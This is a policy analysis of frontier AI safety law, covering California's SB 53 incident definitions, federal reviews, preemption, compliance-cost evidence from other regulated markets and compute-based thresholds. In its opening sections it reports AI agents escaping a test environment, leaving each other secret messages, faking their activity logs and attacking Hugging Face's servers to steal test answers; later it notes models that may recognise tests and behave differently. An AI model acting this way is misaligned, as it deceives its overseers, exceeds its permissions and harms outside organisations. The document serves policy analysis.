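SB 53 requires a developer to report a "critical safety incident", which it defines as any of these:

- someone gains access to a model's weights without permission, or alters or steals them, and this results in death or injury;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury;
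- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

OpenAI's agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face's servers. The law lists autonomous cyberattacks as catastrophic conduct, but nobody was killed or injured in this one, and the damage was far below $1 billion. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, told the August hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold".

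The clause on deception comes closest to applying. According to Pho's account of an investigation by METR, agents left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. About 1,200 of them found the message board, and 700 joined the attack, which was an attempt to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. The test measured hacking skill and was not designed to provoke deception, so the exception for tests may not have applied. The deception would also have to show a materially higher risk of a catastrophe, and a reasonable official could have found that it did. Snow answered on August 10. METR's report came out later that month, and the office did not change its position afterwards. A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

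That is a fair aim, because an agency that received a report of every software fault would struggle to find the important ones. But most of the definition requires someone to have been hurt already, so the state mainly learns of disasters and misses the warnings before them. American aviation had this problem in 1974. A United Airlines crew misunderstood an approach to an airport near Washington and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no system for telling other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The government then created a confidential system for reporting near misses, which began in 1976 and still operates. Similar near misses in AI did not trigger California's law, including the Hugging Face attack and the incidents, later disclosed by Anthropic and Meta, in which their models also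 entered other organisations' systems.

The EU's Code would fit such an event better, because it gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach even if no one is injured. But the Act covers developers that put models on the European market, and lawyers could dispute how far it applies to a model that a company was still testing in the United States.

### What Wiener and OpenAI want changed

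Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that he believed his vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have covered the attack, and that critics who had called such risks science fiction had been wrong. Nathan Calvin, whose organisation sponsored SB 1047, argued that mandatory audits and a duty to take further precautions could have helped prevent such incidents. Calvin's claim is harder to establish than Wiener's point about reporting, because an auditor who checked OpenAI's compliance once a year might have missed a flaw in one test environment.

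On August 21, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed. *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026) describes the company as the first major laboratory to call for changes to the law. OpenAI wants developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to improve cybersecurity throughout development. It would define an incident as conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

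The new definition would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but it might not cover every similar event. Pho mentions a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May, which the definition could miss if they took no confidential information. It would also miss a model that deceived its own developer without touching anyone else's systems. A company that has just had one kind of accident will naturally propose a rule about that kind, so legislators should also consider other kinds of accident that might come next.

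According to *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026), Newsom ordered state agencies on September 18 to recommend by November 16 whether California should require independent verification, embedded auditors, kill switches and wider incident reporting. The order cannot create those duties itself. A new California law normally takes effect the following January unless two-thirds of legislators vote to treat it as urgent (Moses, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta is also investigating the Hugging Face attack. Even if the attack was not reportable, he could find a violation if, for instance, OpenAI failed to follow its own framework or misdescribed its safeguards.

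### Carnegie's view of the first year

In a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report, Singer, Ziosi and others judge SB 53 mainly by how much evidence it produces for later laws. They call the law a critical first step and argue that California's early decisions will shape how the state manages risk for years. The state must decide which companies the law should cover, how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort the reports they receive.

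By that standard, the law failed its first large test, because the public learned of the Hugging Face attack from OpenAI and from investigators whom OpenAI had let in. Officials might have learned something about the danger beforehand from the confidential summaries, but nobody outside the state government and the company can tell whether they did. Ziosi and colleagues want California to ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents, build its capacity to evaluate models, and prepare for AI systems that automate AI research.

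California's SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. The Office of Emergency Services must review incident reports, but the law gives it no power to enter a laboratory, test a model or demand the evidence behind a summary. The Attorney General can issue subpoenas under general state law, though usually only after something has raised suspicion. Starting in 2028, Illinois will require regular audits, in which auditors must have access to unredacted documents and report whether each company has substantially complied.

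Several contributors to the Carnegie report have since changed jobs. One writer now works for California's Office of Emergency Services, another works for Anthropic, and a member of the report's advisory group works for OpenAI. These moves suggest, without discrediting the report, that few people have the expertise to write these rules, enforce them or advise the companies that must obey them.

### Washington's voluntary review

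The executive branch has acted without a federal frontier safety law. After Anthropic restricted Mythos in April 2026, Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was studying an order under which models with major security implications would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". CSIS describes the order that followed in June as a voluntary framework through which companies can give the government access to their models before release, and the order did not require proof of safety.

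On June 12 the government took a much more forceful step, an export control directive that blocked anyone but US citizens from using Mythos or Fable, another Anthropic model. This appears to be the episode Rasser describes, in which two leading American models went offline worldwide for 18 days. A company that serves millions of customers over the internet can't easily check each one's citizenship, so a ban on foreigners can amount to a shutdown for everyone.

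According to the Washington Examiner, President Trump announced a third initiative on October 4, a "Super Intelligence Force" led by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. It has barely started and has until December 31 to hire auditors. A frontier developer may therefore soon deal with both CAISI's testers and a separate group of federal auditors, although Congress has not given either group licensing power.

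### When refusal has a price

The June order lets companies refuse a review, but the export directive showed that the same government can act against a model that worries it. Suppose a review would cost a developer $20 million in delays, and an 18-day shutdown would cost it $50 million a day, or $900 million. The developer should accept the review if refusing would raise the chance of a shutdown by more than about 2.2 percentage points ($20 million/$900 million). A company may therefore cooperate without any official threatening it, because it suspects that doing so makes trouble slightly less likely.

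Anthropic already had a testing agreement with CAISI when the directive arrived in June, so the government acted against a company that was cooperating. That weakens the claim that officials used export controls to force companies into reviews. It also means a voluntary agreement offers a developer little protection.

The US Supreme Court considered a similar question about free speech in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), in which the gun-rights group claimed that a New York regulator had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it. The justices held unanimously that officials may not coerce private companies into punishing someone's speech. The test is whether a reasonable person would understand the official's conduct, in context, as a threat of government action. The court looked at the regulator's power over the insurers as well as her words. The case does not directly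 govern safety tests, but its reasoning suggests that complying with a request is less voluntary when the agency making it has power over a company's exports or contracts.

Such pressure could make companies more careful, as supporters of binding rules want, but it lacks most of a statute's protections. A developer cannot look up in advance what would satisfy the government, and a rival may be treated differently. Congress has also exempted decisions under the main export-control statute from most of the usual requirements for public comment and court review. Critics of regulation worry that officials will use safety powers to favour or punish particular companies, and informal pressure gives officials more room to do that than a written rule would.

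### The dispute over preemption

Whether the state laws survive depends partly on the federal government. The administration regards them as an obstacle to innovation. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it called for limiting AI-related federal funding for states with burdensome rules, and the executive order of December 2025 set up the task force that can challenge state laws in court. Moses lists California's laws among the task force's targets.

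An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the task force has to persuade a judge that the state law conflicts with an existing federal law or with the Constitution. SB 53 may be most vulnerable to a free-speech challenge, because it compels companies to publish their views on risk. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of another California law, which had required social media companies to explain how they defined categories such as hate speech and misinformation. The state could reply that a report on biological-weapons tests is more factual than an opinion about misinformation. That argument is reasonable, but a framework also contains a company's judgments about how much danger is acceptable.

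Congress can override state laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, but the draft Great American AI Act has since revived the idea of a single national statute. The statute's effect on safety would depend on whether Congress sets a ceiling, which states may not exceed, or a floor, which they may. A ceiling at California's level would cancel Illinois's audits before the first one took place, while a floor at that level would keep the audits and extend California's duties to the whole country.

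Supporters of preemption argue that frontier models are a national matter, and some of them want strict rules. Representative Ro Khanna, who had urged Newsom to veto SB 1047, told Mission Local after the Hugging Face attack that he did not regret doing so, because the federal government was better placed to regulate. His position has become harder to defend because two more years have passed without a federal law. CSIS sees state laws as experiments that can inform Congress.

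The three enacted state laws on frontier safety share their thresholds, their definition of catastrophic risk and their central duty, so a company can write one framework for all of them. The usual complaint that state laws subject companies to a patchwork of conflicting rules is therefore an exaggeration for frontier safety, though Levi and colleagues use the word "patchwork" for the new state laws on AI. CSIS compared nine laws, bills and voluntary frameworks and found the same four elements in all of them: a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk reduction. It attributes this less to states copying Europe than to the same companies, researchers and advocacy groups advising everyone.

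The remaining differences are in deadlines, audits and fines, and a company can satisfy every state by following the strictest rules, which means reporting incidents within 72 hours and hiring an auditor for Illinois. That is manageable for a developer with more than $500 million in revenue, but it gives the strictest state national influence. Illinois has less than 4 percent of the country's population, yet its legislators have in effect required an audit of every large frontier developer operating there. Supporters of the audits will see this as healthy experimentation, but critics can fairly object that Americans in other states had no vote on them.

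Legislators in California and Illinois have planned for federal rules. California's law, SB 53, will let a developer meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent federal standard, which could be a guidance document instead of a statute. Illinois's bill, as it stood when it left the state senate, would accept a federal substitute only if it also required equivalent independent audits. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a developer and a federal agency. Since most leading developers sell to the government, federal officials could weaken parts of the law through contract terms, without a vote in Congress or a court ruling. SB 53 bars California's cities and counties from writing their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier developers, and Illinois has likewise reserved AI regulation to the state.

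## What other regulated markets show about compliance costs and concentration

The frontier laws are too new for anyone to measure their effect on competition, but economists have used older rules in other markets to test whether compliance costs protect established companies. Their results depend heavily on who had to comply.

### Website technology under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect on May 25, 2018. It restricts how companies of any size collect and share personal data, with fines of up to 4 percent of worldwide revenue. The law put pressure on websites because most rely on outside vendors to sell advertising, count visitors or host videos, and those vendors often receive data about each visitor.

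*Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked the vendors used by more than 27,000 popular websites. A week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect, the sites' use of vendors had fallen by 15 percent, and they had mostly kept the large vendors. Concentration among the vendors rose 17 percent, from 146 to 171 on an index that adds up the squares of each vendor's percentage market share. A monopoly scores 10,000 on this index, and a hundred equal companies score 100.

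Google and Facebook account for the whole increase, since the index fell by 6 percent without them. Sites that had used both Google's advertising service and a competitor's and then dropped one kept Google's 98.9 percent of the time. Google's share of the market grew, but the market shrank and both companies lost customers. Use of Google Analytics, for example, fell from 78 to 72 percent of sites.

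Johnson and colleagues found that concentration rose almost as much on sites without a consent tool as on sites with one. The websites themselves were choosing large vendors, perhaps because a large vendor seemed less likely to get them into legal trouble or offered a better product. Some economists had expected the law to favour large companies for a different reason, that people would more readily consent to sharing data with a familiar name.

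By the end of 2018 the overall index had returned to its starting level, though advertising remained 6 percent more concentrated. Regulators fined nobody in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have returned to their old vendors once they saw no enforcement. The law's later effects are also hard to separate from ordinary growth in the industry, because the GDPR reached so many websites that the economists had no clean comparison group. Their figures for the first week are more reliable. The economists had no price data, so they could not tell whether Google used its larger share to charge more.

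### Apps that left and apps that never arrived

A second GDPR study reported much larger effects. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the rate of new app launches fell by 47 percent.

The economists argue that the missing new apps matter most, because developers can't predict which apps will succeed. If success were completely random, a rule that halved the number of new apps would also halve the number of future hits. The data came close to this, as the number of new apps that reached 10,000 installations within a year fell nearly as much as the number of new apps overall. From this, the economists estimated that users would eventually lose about a third of the value they got from apps.

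Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that Google itself had caused much of the disappearance of apps. It was removing outdated apps on a large scale for the first time in its store's ten years, and the number of apps fell by more than 116,000 in a single day, over a month before the GDPR applied. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store lost about a tenth of its apps after the law applied, roughly the same share as before.

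This reply badly weakens the claim about departures but does less damage to the one about new apps. Janßen and colleagues show that the number of new apps also fell by about half on Apple's store, which Google's purge cannot explain. But the number began to fall before the law took effect, perhaps because developers anticipated it or because the app market was maturing. The law probably had some effect, since one in seven of 650 German developers surveyed reported removing an app because of the new requirements and costs. The survey cannot show that the effect was as large as the economists estimate.

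### New medicines after 1962

After the thalidomide disaster, Congress required American drug companies to prove that a new medicine was effective as well as safe. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) compared the years before and after the change. A Stanford University table of Peltzman's counts shows that companies introduced an average of 42 new chemical entities (drugs with an active ingredient not sold before) a year from 1951 to 1962, but only 16 a year from 1963 to 1970. Peltzman concluded that patients lost far more from going without good drugs than they saved by not buying useless ones, and put the net loss at the equivalent of a 5 to 10 percent tax on drug purchases.

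The main weakness of Peltzman's analysis is that other things changed in the same years. Thalidomide would have made companies and doctors more cautious even without a new law, and chemists may have already found many of the easier drugs. New drug introductions in the United States peaked around 1959, before the law, and innovation also slowed in Britain, which had not passed the same law. McGuire, Nelson and Spavins (1975) commented on the analysis in the journal that published it. Some of the lost drugs would have been worthless. When American regulators reviewed products approved before 1962, they found about 1,050 of some 3,400 ineffective.

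Peltzman's figures cover the industry as a whole, but Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, grouped companies by research spending and used British trends to estimate what would have happened without the American rules. Small American companies suffered "devastating reductions" in research productivity. The largest companies apparently benefited, because they gained more sales from weaker competition than they lost through less productive research.

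This is the best evidence here that safety regulation can help large companies, because it comes from a product-safety rule and includes a foreign comparison. Its main weakness is that it assumes British and American drug research would otherwise have followed the same path. Britain also tightened its drug rules during this period, though less than the United States did.

### Cement plants

A cement plant serves mostly local customers, because cement is heavy and cheap. A typical American regional market has about four producers, so it resembles frontier AI more than the app market does. In 1990 Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require permits for existing plants and additional environmental certification for new ones.

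Ryan (2012), in *The Costs of Environmental Regulation in a Concentrated Industry*, used data on the industry from 1980 to 1999, which include 15 new entries before the change and four after it. He modeled how companies decide whether to enter, expand or leave, and inferred their costs from their actual decisions. The average cost of entering rose by 22 percent, from about $183 million to $223 million, while other costs did not change significantly.

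Ryan then simulated a market with two established producers and two potential entrants. Under the higher entry cost, the market had four producers for about 40 percent less time. Cement prices rose by about 2 percent, and the largest producer's profit rose by 6 percent, or $33 million. A regulator who counted only the cost of permits would have expected that producer to lose money.

When Ryan simulated a market with no established producers, the companies' combined profits fell. Each had to pay the higher entry cost, and they competed away whatever they gained from having fewer rivals. The rule therefore helped companies that had entered before it applied.

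The estimate of the largest producer's gain has a standard error of $19 million, so the true figure could be close to zero. Industry sources put the direct cost of certifying a new plant at only $5 million to $10 million, far less than the $40 million increase Ryan inferred. Certification may have raised costs indirectly, such as through delay, or something else may have discouraged new plants after 1990. Ryan deliberately left out the benefits of cleaner air, so his results do not show that the rule was a mistake.

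### French companies with 49 employees

France offers evidence on rules that exempt small companies. During the period economists have studied, companies there with 50 or more employees had to set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties that smaller companies did not have. Tax records show many companies with 49 employees and far fewer with 50.

Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016), in *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution*, analysed French companies from 1995 to 2007. They compared the actual pattern of company sizes with the smooth one economists usually find, and calculated how costly the rules would have to be to explain the difference. They found a cost equivalent to a 2.3 percent tax on labour, or €46,000 a year for a company with a €2 million payroll. They estimated the loss to the economy at 3.4 percent of GDP, mainly because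 French wages do not fall easily, so the rules cause unemployment. With fully flexible wages, the loss would be 1.3 percent.

The main winners were small companies, which avoided the duties and paid lower wages because larger companies hired fewer people. Workers lost the most, and large companies also lost. This is the reverse of entrenchment, though an economy can suffer when its best small companies stop growing.

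Many of those companies may have grown past 50 employees and reported a lower number to the tax authorities, with little risk of punishment. When Askenazy, Breda and Pecheu (2022), in *Under-Reporting of Firm Size Around Size-Dependent Regulation Thresholds*, counted employees from social security records, which employers cannot easily manipulate, the peak at 49 disappeared. If companies did under-report, the rules held back growth much less than the earlier estimate implies, and many workers did not get the representation the law promised them. The two studies disagree about the cost of the rules, but both suggest that companies pay close attention to thresholds.

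### When disclosure helped smaller companies

Rules can also help a lesser-known company by giving buyers a reason to trust it. In the American stock market, for example, companies listed on the main exchanges had to publish audited accounts from 1934, but most companies whose shares traded "over the counter", through dealers, did not. In 1964 Congress extended the requirement to the larger over-the-counter companies.

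*Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2006) compares the over-the-counter companies that had to disclose the most new information with listed companies that already disclosed it. Between the law's proposal and the time it took effect, shares in the first group gained between 11.5 and 22.1 percent more. A higher share price lets a company raise the same money by selling fewer shares, so the rule made it cheaper for these companies to grow. However, over-the-counter shares differed from listed ones in other ways and might have risen faster anyway.

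The benefit did not extend to every small company. In 1999 regulators imposed similar duties on much smaller companies, whose shares traded on an electronic bulletin board. Brian Bushee and Christian Leuz found in *Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation* (2005) that about three-quarters of the companies not already filing reports left the board instead of complying. Shares of the companies that had already been filing rose and became easier to trade. Disclosure rules can build trust in a market while costing its smallest companies more than they gain from that trust.

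Bommasani and colleagues expect transparency about AI models to increase competition as well as public trust. A hospital that has never heard of a developer might buy from it if an outside body had checked its model. The GDPR allowed for certificates of this kind, but regulators did not approve the first Europe-wide seal until 2022, so websites that wanted to avoid legal trouble in 2018 had little except a vendor's name to judge it by.

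### What compliance with AI laws costs

The best-known estimates of AI compliance costs are for high-risk applications, such as software that screens job applicants, but people sometimes quote them as if they applied to frontier models. When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The total is about 5 to 9 percent of the system's value.

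A supporting study led by the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank, also estimated the cost of a quality-management system, the internal procedures that the Act requires. A company without one would pay €193,000 to €330,000 to set it up and about €71,000 a year to maintain it. The higher set-up cost is 3.3 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in €10 million, but 0.003 percent for one that takes in €10 billion. The worry about small companies is therefore reasonable for high-risk applications.

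The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank critical of the Act, used the same study to predict a cost of €31 billion to the European economy over five years. CEPS researchers objected that the figure relied on a worst case, in which companies had none of the required practices in place, and applied it too widely, since they expected only 5 to 15 percent of AI applications to count as high-risk. None of these estimates covers frontier models, because the 2021 proposal contained no separate duties for them.

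Estimates of compliance costs for frontier models are much harder to find, and none for the three American state laws is widely cited. Belfield (2024) asserts in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that compliance would be "a small fraction" of the cost of development, but does not measure it.

A rough calculation supports him. Suppose a developer employs 20 people to write its framework, assess risks and file reports, at $500,000 each including overheads, and pays another $5 million for the yearly audit that Illinois will require. The total is $15 million a year, three times the fixed cost in the earlier example.

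Developers rarely publish what they spend on training, but Ben Cottier and colleagues estimated in *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) that the chips and energy used to train GPT-4 cost about $40 million. They found that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown about 2.4-fold a year since 2016, and projected that the largest would exceed $1 billion by 2027. The $15 million compliance bill would be 1.5 percent of the cost of a $1 billion training run, and a smaller share of total spending, because developers also pay for researchers, experiments and failed attempts. For a company just above the state laws' threshold of $500 million in revenue, the same bill would be 3 percent of revenue, which is noticeable but unlikely to put it out of business.

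Safety measures can cost far more than paperwork. OpenAI estimates that the kind of monitoring it wants California to require adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the monitored activity, which would be $200 million if a $1 billion training run were monitored throughout. Because this cost grows with the amount of computation, it gives the largest companies little advantage.

### What chips and capital already do

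The price of training had concentrated frontier development before any of these laws took effect. In 2024 Belfield estimated that regulators needed to watch between five and ten companies, and argued that no academic group, open-source project or start-up could raise the money for the largest training runs. If training computation kept growing at the same rate, the leading run in 2030 would need hundreds of billions of dollars of investment, tens of millions of advanced chips and about 5 gigawatts of power, as much as a city of a million people uses. Chip supply is also concentrated, with only one to three companies at many stages of production.

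Compared with these sums, $15 million a year is too little to keep out a company that could otherwise compete. But Belfield's argument depends on computation remaining the main source of progress, and he acknowledges that better algorithms could weaken it. DeepSeek trained the model behind R1 for a small fraction of what American companies were spending, and the best open models now trail the leaders by only a few months. The barrier to entry is very high at the frontier but lower just behind it, so compliance costs matter more to the companies just behind.

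Each frontier developer also matters more because there are so few. Five developers with equal shares would score 2,000 on the index that Johnson and colleagues used. If one left and the others divided its customers equally, the score would rise to 2,500. In a market this concentrated, American regulators scrutinize mergers that raise the index by about 100 points. Compliance costs alone are unlikely to drive out a frontier developer, but if they did, they would seriously damage competition.

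### Which findings carry over to AI

The differences among these cases depend partly on whether a rule covered small companies and whether established companies had to pay as much as newcomers.

| Rule | Small companies covered? | Established companies pay too? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Yes | Yes |
| US drug law of 1962 | Yes | Yes, for each new drug |
| Clean-air rules for cement | Yes | For permits, but not for certifying new plants |
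| French labour rules | No | Yes |
| Current frontier laws | Largely exempt | Yes, for each new model |

The frontier AI laws most resemble the French rules, which helped small companies at the expense of large ones. The French experience also suggests that a developer near a legal threshold may adjust what it reports, especially its training computation, which is harder to check than its revenue.

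The cement result applies less well to frontier AI. An established cement producer could keep running its old kilns for decades while newcomers paid for certification. A frontier developer replaces its models within months and must report on each new one, so starting early saves it little. A law that permanently exempted models already on the market would protect established developers slightly more, but those models lose their value quickly.

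The app study is a reason not to apply frontier duties to the thousands of companies that build products on frontier models. Nobody can tell in advance which products will succeed, and many of these companies could not afford a compliance team. Current frontier laws do not cover these companies unless they also train or heavily modify a very large model.

Websites chose Google under the GDPR, apparently in part because they worried about their own legal risk. Buyers of AI models may act similarly, even where small developers are exempt from regulation. A bank, for example, could prefer a developer that publishes a safety framework and submits to audits. An exempt start-up would save the cost of compliance but lack the evidence such a customer wants. Letting small developers volunteer for the same audits, perhaps at public expense, would give them a way to compete for these customers.

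Thomas's drug study is more relevant to the bills now before Congress than to the laws in force. Proving that a drug worked took years of trials, which favoured companies with other products to sell in the meantime. A licence for frontier models could impose a similar wait, which disclosure laws do not. The risk of entrenchment would then depend much more on how quickly the licensing agency worked than on the cost of the paperwork.

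## Setting thresholds by computing power, capability or company size

Most proposed compromises set a threshold above which developers have strict duties and below which they have few or none. Supporters of binding standards get enforceable rules for the few companies whose models could cause a catastrophe, and people who worry about entrenchment get an exemption for almost everyone else. The compromise works only if the threshold separates dangerous models from harmless ones. Nobody can measure danger directly, so legislators use a proxy, either the computation that went into a model, its test results, or the size of the company that made it.

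### Counting operations

A compute threshold is a quantity of training computation above which legal duties apply. The rule of thumb that gave DeepSeek's total, six operations per parameter per token, can be written as a formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

To process one token, a computer performs about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes roughly twice as much arithmetic, so training takes about six operations per parameter for each token.

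For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, close to the largest Llama model that Meta released in 2024, the formula gives 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is well above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ but only about a third of California's threshold of 10²⁶, so the developer would have safety duties in Europe but none under California's frontier law. To reach California's threshold with a model of the same size, the developer would need about 42 trillion training tokens.

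A developer can do this calculation before training starts, so it knows whether the law will apply. Nobody has to agree on what makes a model dangerous to do it. An auditor can check the answer using the hardware and the bills for chips and electricity. If 10,000 chips can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, and they run at 40 percent of that speed for 90 days, they perform about 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, accept that the measure is imprecise and defend it as a way to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

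### How many models are over the line

As chips improve and budgets grow, a fixed computing threshold should cover more models each year. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 165 models would exceed the EU's threshold by the end of 2028 (90 percent range, 103 to 306) and that 81 would exceed California's (45 to 148). They assumed that the computing power used for AI would grow about fourfold a year, and that developers would divide training computation between large and small models much as they had from 2017 to 2023.

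So far the count has grown slowly. When Kumar and Manning wrote in April 2025, Epoch AI's estimates showed about 30 public models above the EU's line and two above California's. In May 2026, CSIS used Epoch AI's estimates to count about 18 above the EU's line and three above California's. The drop from 30 to 18 must reflect different lists or revised estimates, because a model cannot fall back below a fixed line. To reach the forecast 81 on time, the Californian figure would have to grow 27-fold in just over two and a half years. The forecast now looks too high, although companies keep their training computation secret and the public counts probably miss some models.

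These are also counts of models, not companies, and a single developer may release several large models a year. The number of models affects a regulator's workload, but the effect on competition depends on how many developers the law covers.

Kumar and Manning also tested a moving threshold that covers any model trained with at least a tenth as much computation as the largest training run so far. It would cover 14 to 16 new models each year through 2028. But a developer could not tell whether it was covered without knowing how much computation its biggest rival had used, which is a trade secret. And as the frontier advanced, the threshold would rise and stop covering older models that were still as dangerous as when they were released.

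### Reaching the same ability with less computation

Better training methods let developers reach the same performance with less computation. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computation needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate it falls tenfold in about 27 months, so a model that needed 10²⁶ FLOP when California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024 would need about 10²⁵ by late 2026.

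On December 4, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, some of them with much less, and that these included models that advanced the frontier. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, says he attributed many recent gains to better algorithms. The totals include post-training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong forum post. A reply to the post noted that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more, because McCandlish said only "most".

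Anthropic remains a covered developer in California if even one of its models exceeds the threshold, but the law requires it to assess and report on only the models that do. McCandlish said that relying on the threshold alone had also left the Hugging Face attack outside regulation. California officials instead attributed that gap to the law's definition of a reportable incident.

Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ operations for large developers. If training efficiency has kept improving at the rate Ho and colleagues estimated, this tenfold cut would cover models about as capable as those the 2024 threshold covered. McCandlish expects the change to bring in more of Anthropic's models than of most rivals', because the company believes it trains more efficiently. That is some evidence that the proposal is sincere, though outsiders can't check whether Anthropic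 does train more efficiently.

A developer can also save computation by training a model to copy the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that this and similar ways of reusing a model can cut the computation needed by up to about a factor of ten. At that rate, a developer could use 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to match a model that would normally take 9 × 10²⁵, and stay below both thresholds. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest regulators take the saving into account when calculating the total computation for a model built this way. But a factor of ten is the upper end of the estimate, so a fixed multiplier would overstate the capability of models that gained little from reuse. Developers can also add parameters to a model they have already trained, which the two estimate saves 20 to 76 percent of the computation.

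The six-times formula covers pre-training, in which a model learns to predict a huge amount of text. Developers now also use a lot of computation afterwards on reinforcement learning and other training. A law can include that later training by counting all of a model's training, as California's and the EU's do. The American executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, did not make clear whether fine-tuning counted. Pistillo and Villalobos proposed counting fine-tuning once it used more than 15 percent of the original computation, roughly the level at which they found a measurable gain in general performance.

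Computation at the time of use is harder to regulate, because users decide how much to use after the model is released. A model that works longer on a problem, or tries many answers and picks the best, can match a larger model that answers immediately. Pistillo and Villalobos report that using 100 to 1,000 times as much computation per answer can usually make up for a hundredfold cut in training computation. A model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP might then match one trained with 10²⁶.

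The extra cost per answer would deter a company with millions of users, but probably not an attacker. Running a model takes about two operations per parameter per token, so a 10,000-token answer from the 400-billion-parameter model takes 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. A thousand times that is 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, less than a four-millionth of the compute used to train the model. An attacker who needs only one good answer could easily afford that.

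### Letting test results decide

A capability threshold is a measured level of ability above which duties apply. It would work like the if-then rules in companies' safety frameworks, except that a legislature would name the dangerous ability, such as breaking into well-defended networks, and a regulator would approve the test and the cutoff score. If a model scored above the cutoff before release, its developer would have to add safeguards or accept an outside review.

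Capability tests indicate how dangerous a model is better than the amount of computing power used to train it. A threshold based on test results would cover an efficient model like DeepSeek's if it could help an attacker, however little it cost to train, and would exempt an enormous model with no dangerous ability. Legislators would not have to lower the threshold each time training methods improved, though they might need to adjust it as defences changed.

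A May 2024 draft of California's SB 1047 also covered any model trained with enough computation that a developer could reasonably expect it to perform as well on common benchmarks as a 10²⁶ FLOP model from 2024. This clause would have kept up with better algorithms, but developers would have had to predict a model's scores before training it. The final bill dropped the clause and based its thresholds on computation and cost.

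Experts still disagree about which tests measure the dangers that matter, and even a good test can misclassify a model whose ability is near the threshold. Suppose the law applies to models that answer at least 50 of 100 questions correctly, and a model has a 55 percent chance of getting any one question right. It will score below 50 about 13 percent of the time. If its developer runs three such tests with fresh questions and reports only the lowest score, the model avoids the law about 35 percent of the time. A law would therefore have to require developers to report every run.

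A low score is also weaker evidence than a high one. A model that completes a difficult cyberattack in a test clearly has the ability, but one that fails may still have it. The model may have recognised the test and behaved differently, or the tester may have given it too little time or poor tools. A developer that wants to avoid regulation has no reason to provide better tools.

The hardest problem for a law based only on capability tests is that nobody knows which developers it covers until those developers have tested their models. Every start-up would have to pay for tests to prove it was exempt, which would defeat much of the purpose of an exemption.

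The EU combines computing power and capability. Under the AI Act, a model poses systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", and the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has them. A developer above that threshold who disputes the classification has to show that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

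A company-based threshold depends on a developer's revenue or research spending. California's $500 million revenue threshold is one example, though it applies only to developers that have also crossed the compute threshold. Dean Ball, who later helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for relying on company-based thresholds in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They suggested the law might cover companies that spend, for example, $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

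Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that many of the risks come from a developer's conduct as a whole. How well it guards its weights and what it does with models it never releases may matter as much as the properties of any product. Frontier developers also revise their models constantly, so it can be hard to say when a new model begins. Bank supervisors, in a similar situation, examine how a bank manages its risks instead of approving every loan.

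The incidents of 2026 support this argument. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in OpenAI's internal tests, so a rule that applied only from release would have come too late. A company-based rule would have covered the test systems from the start, regardless of how much computation went into those models.

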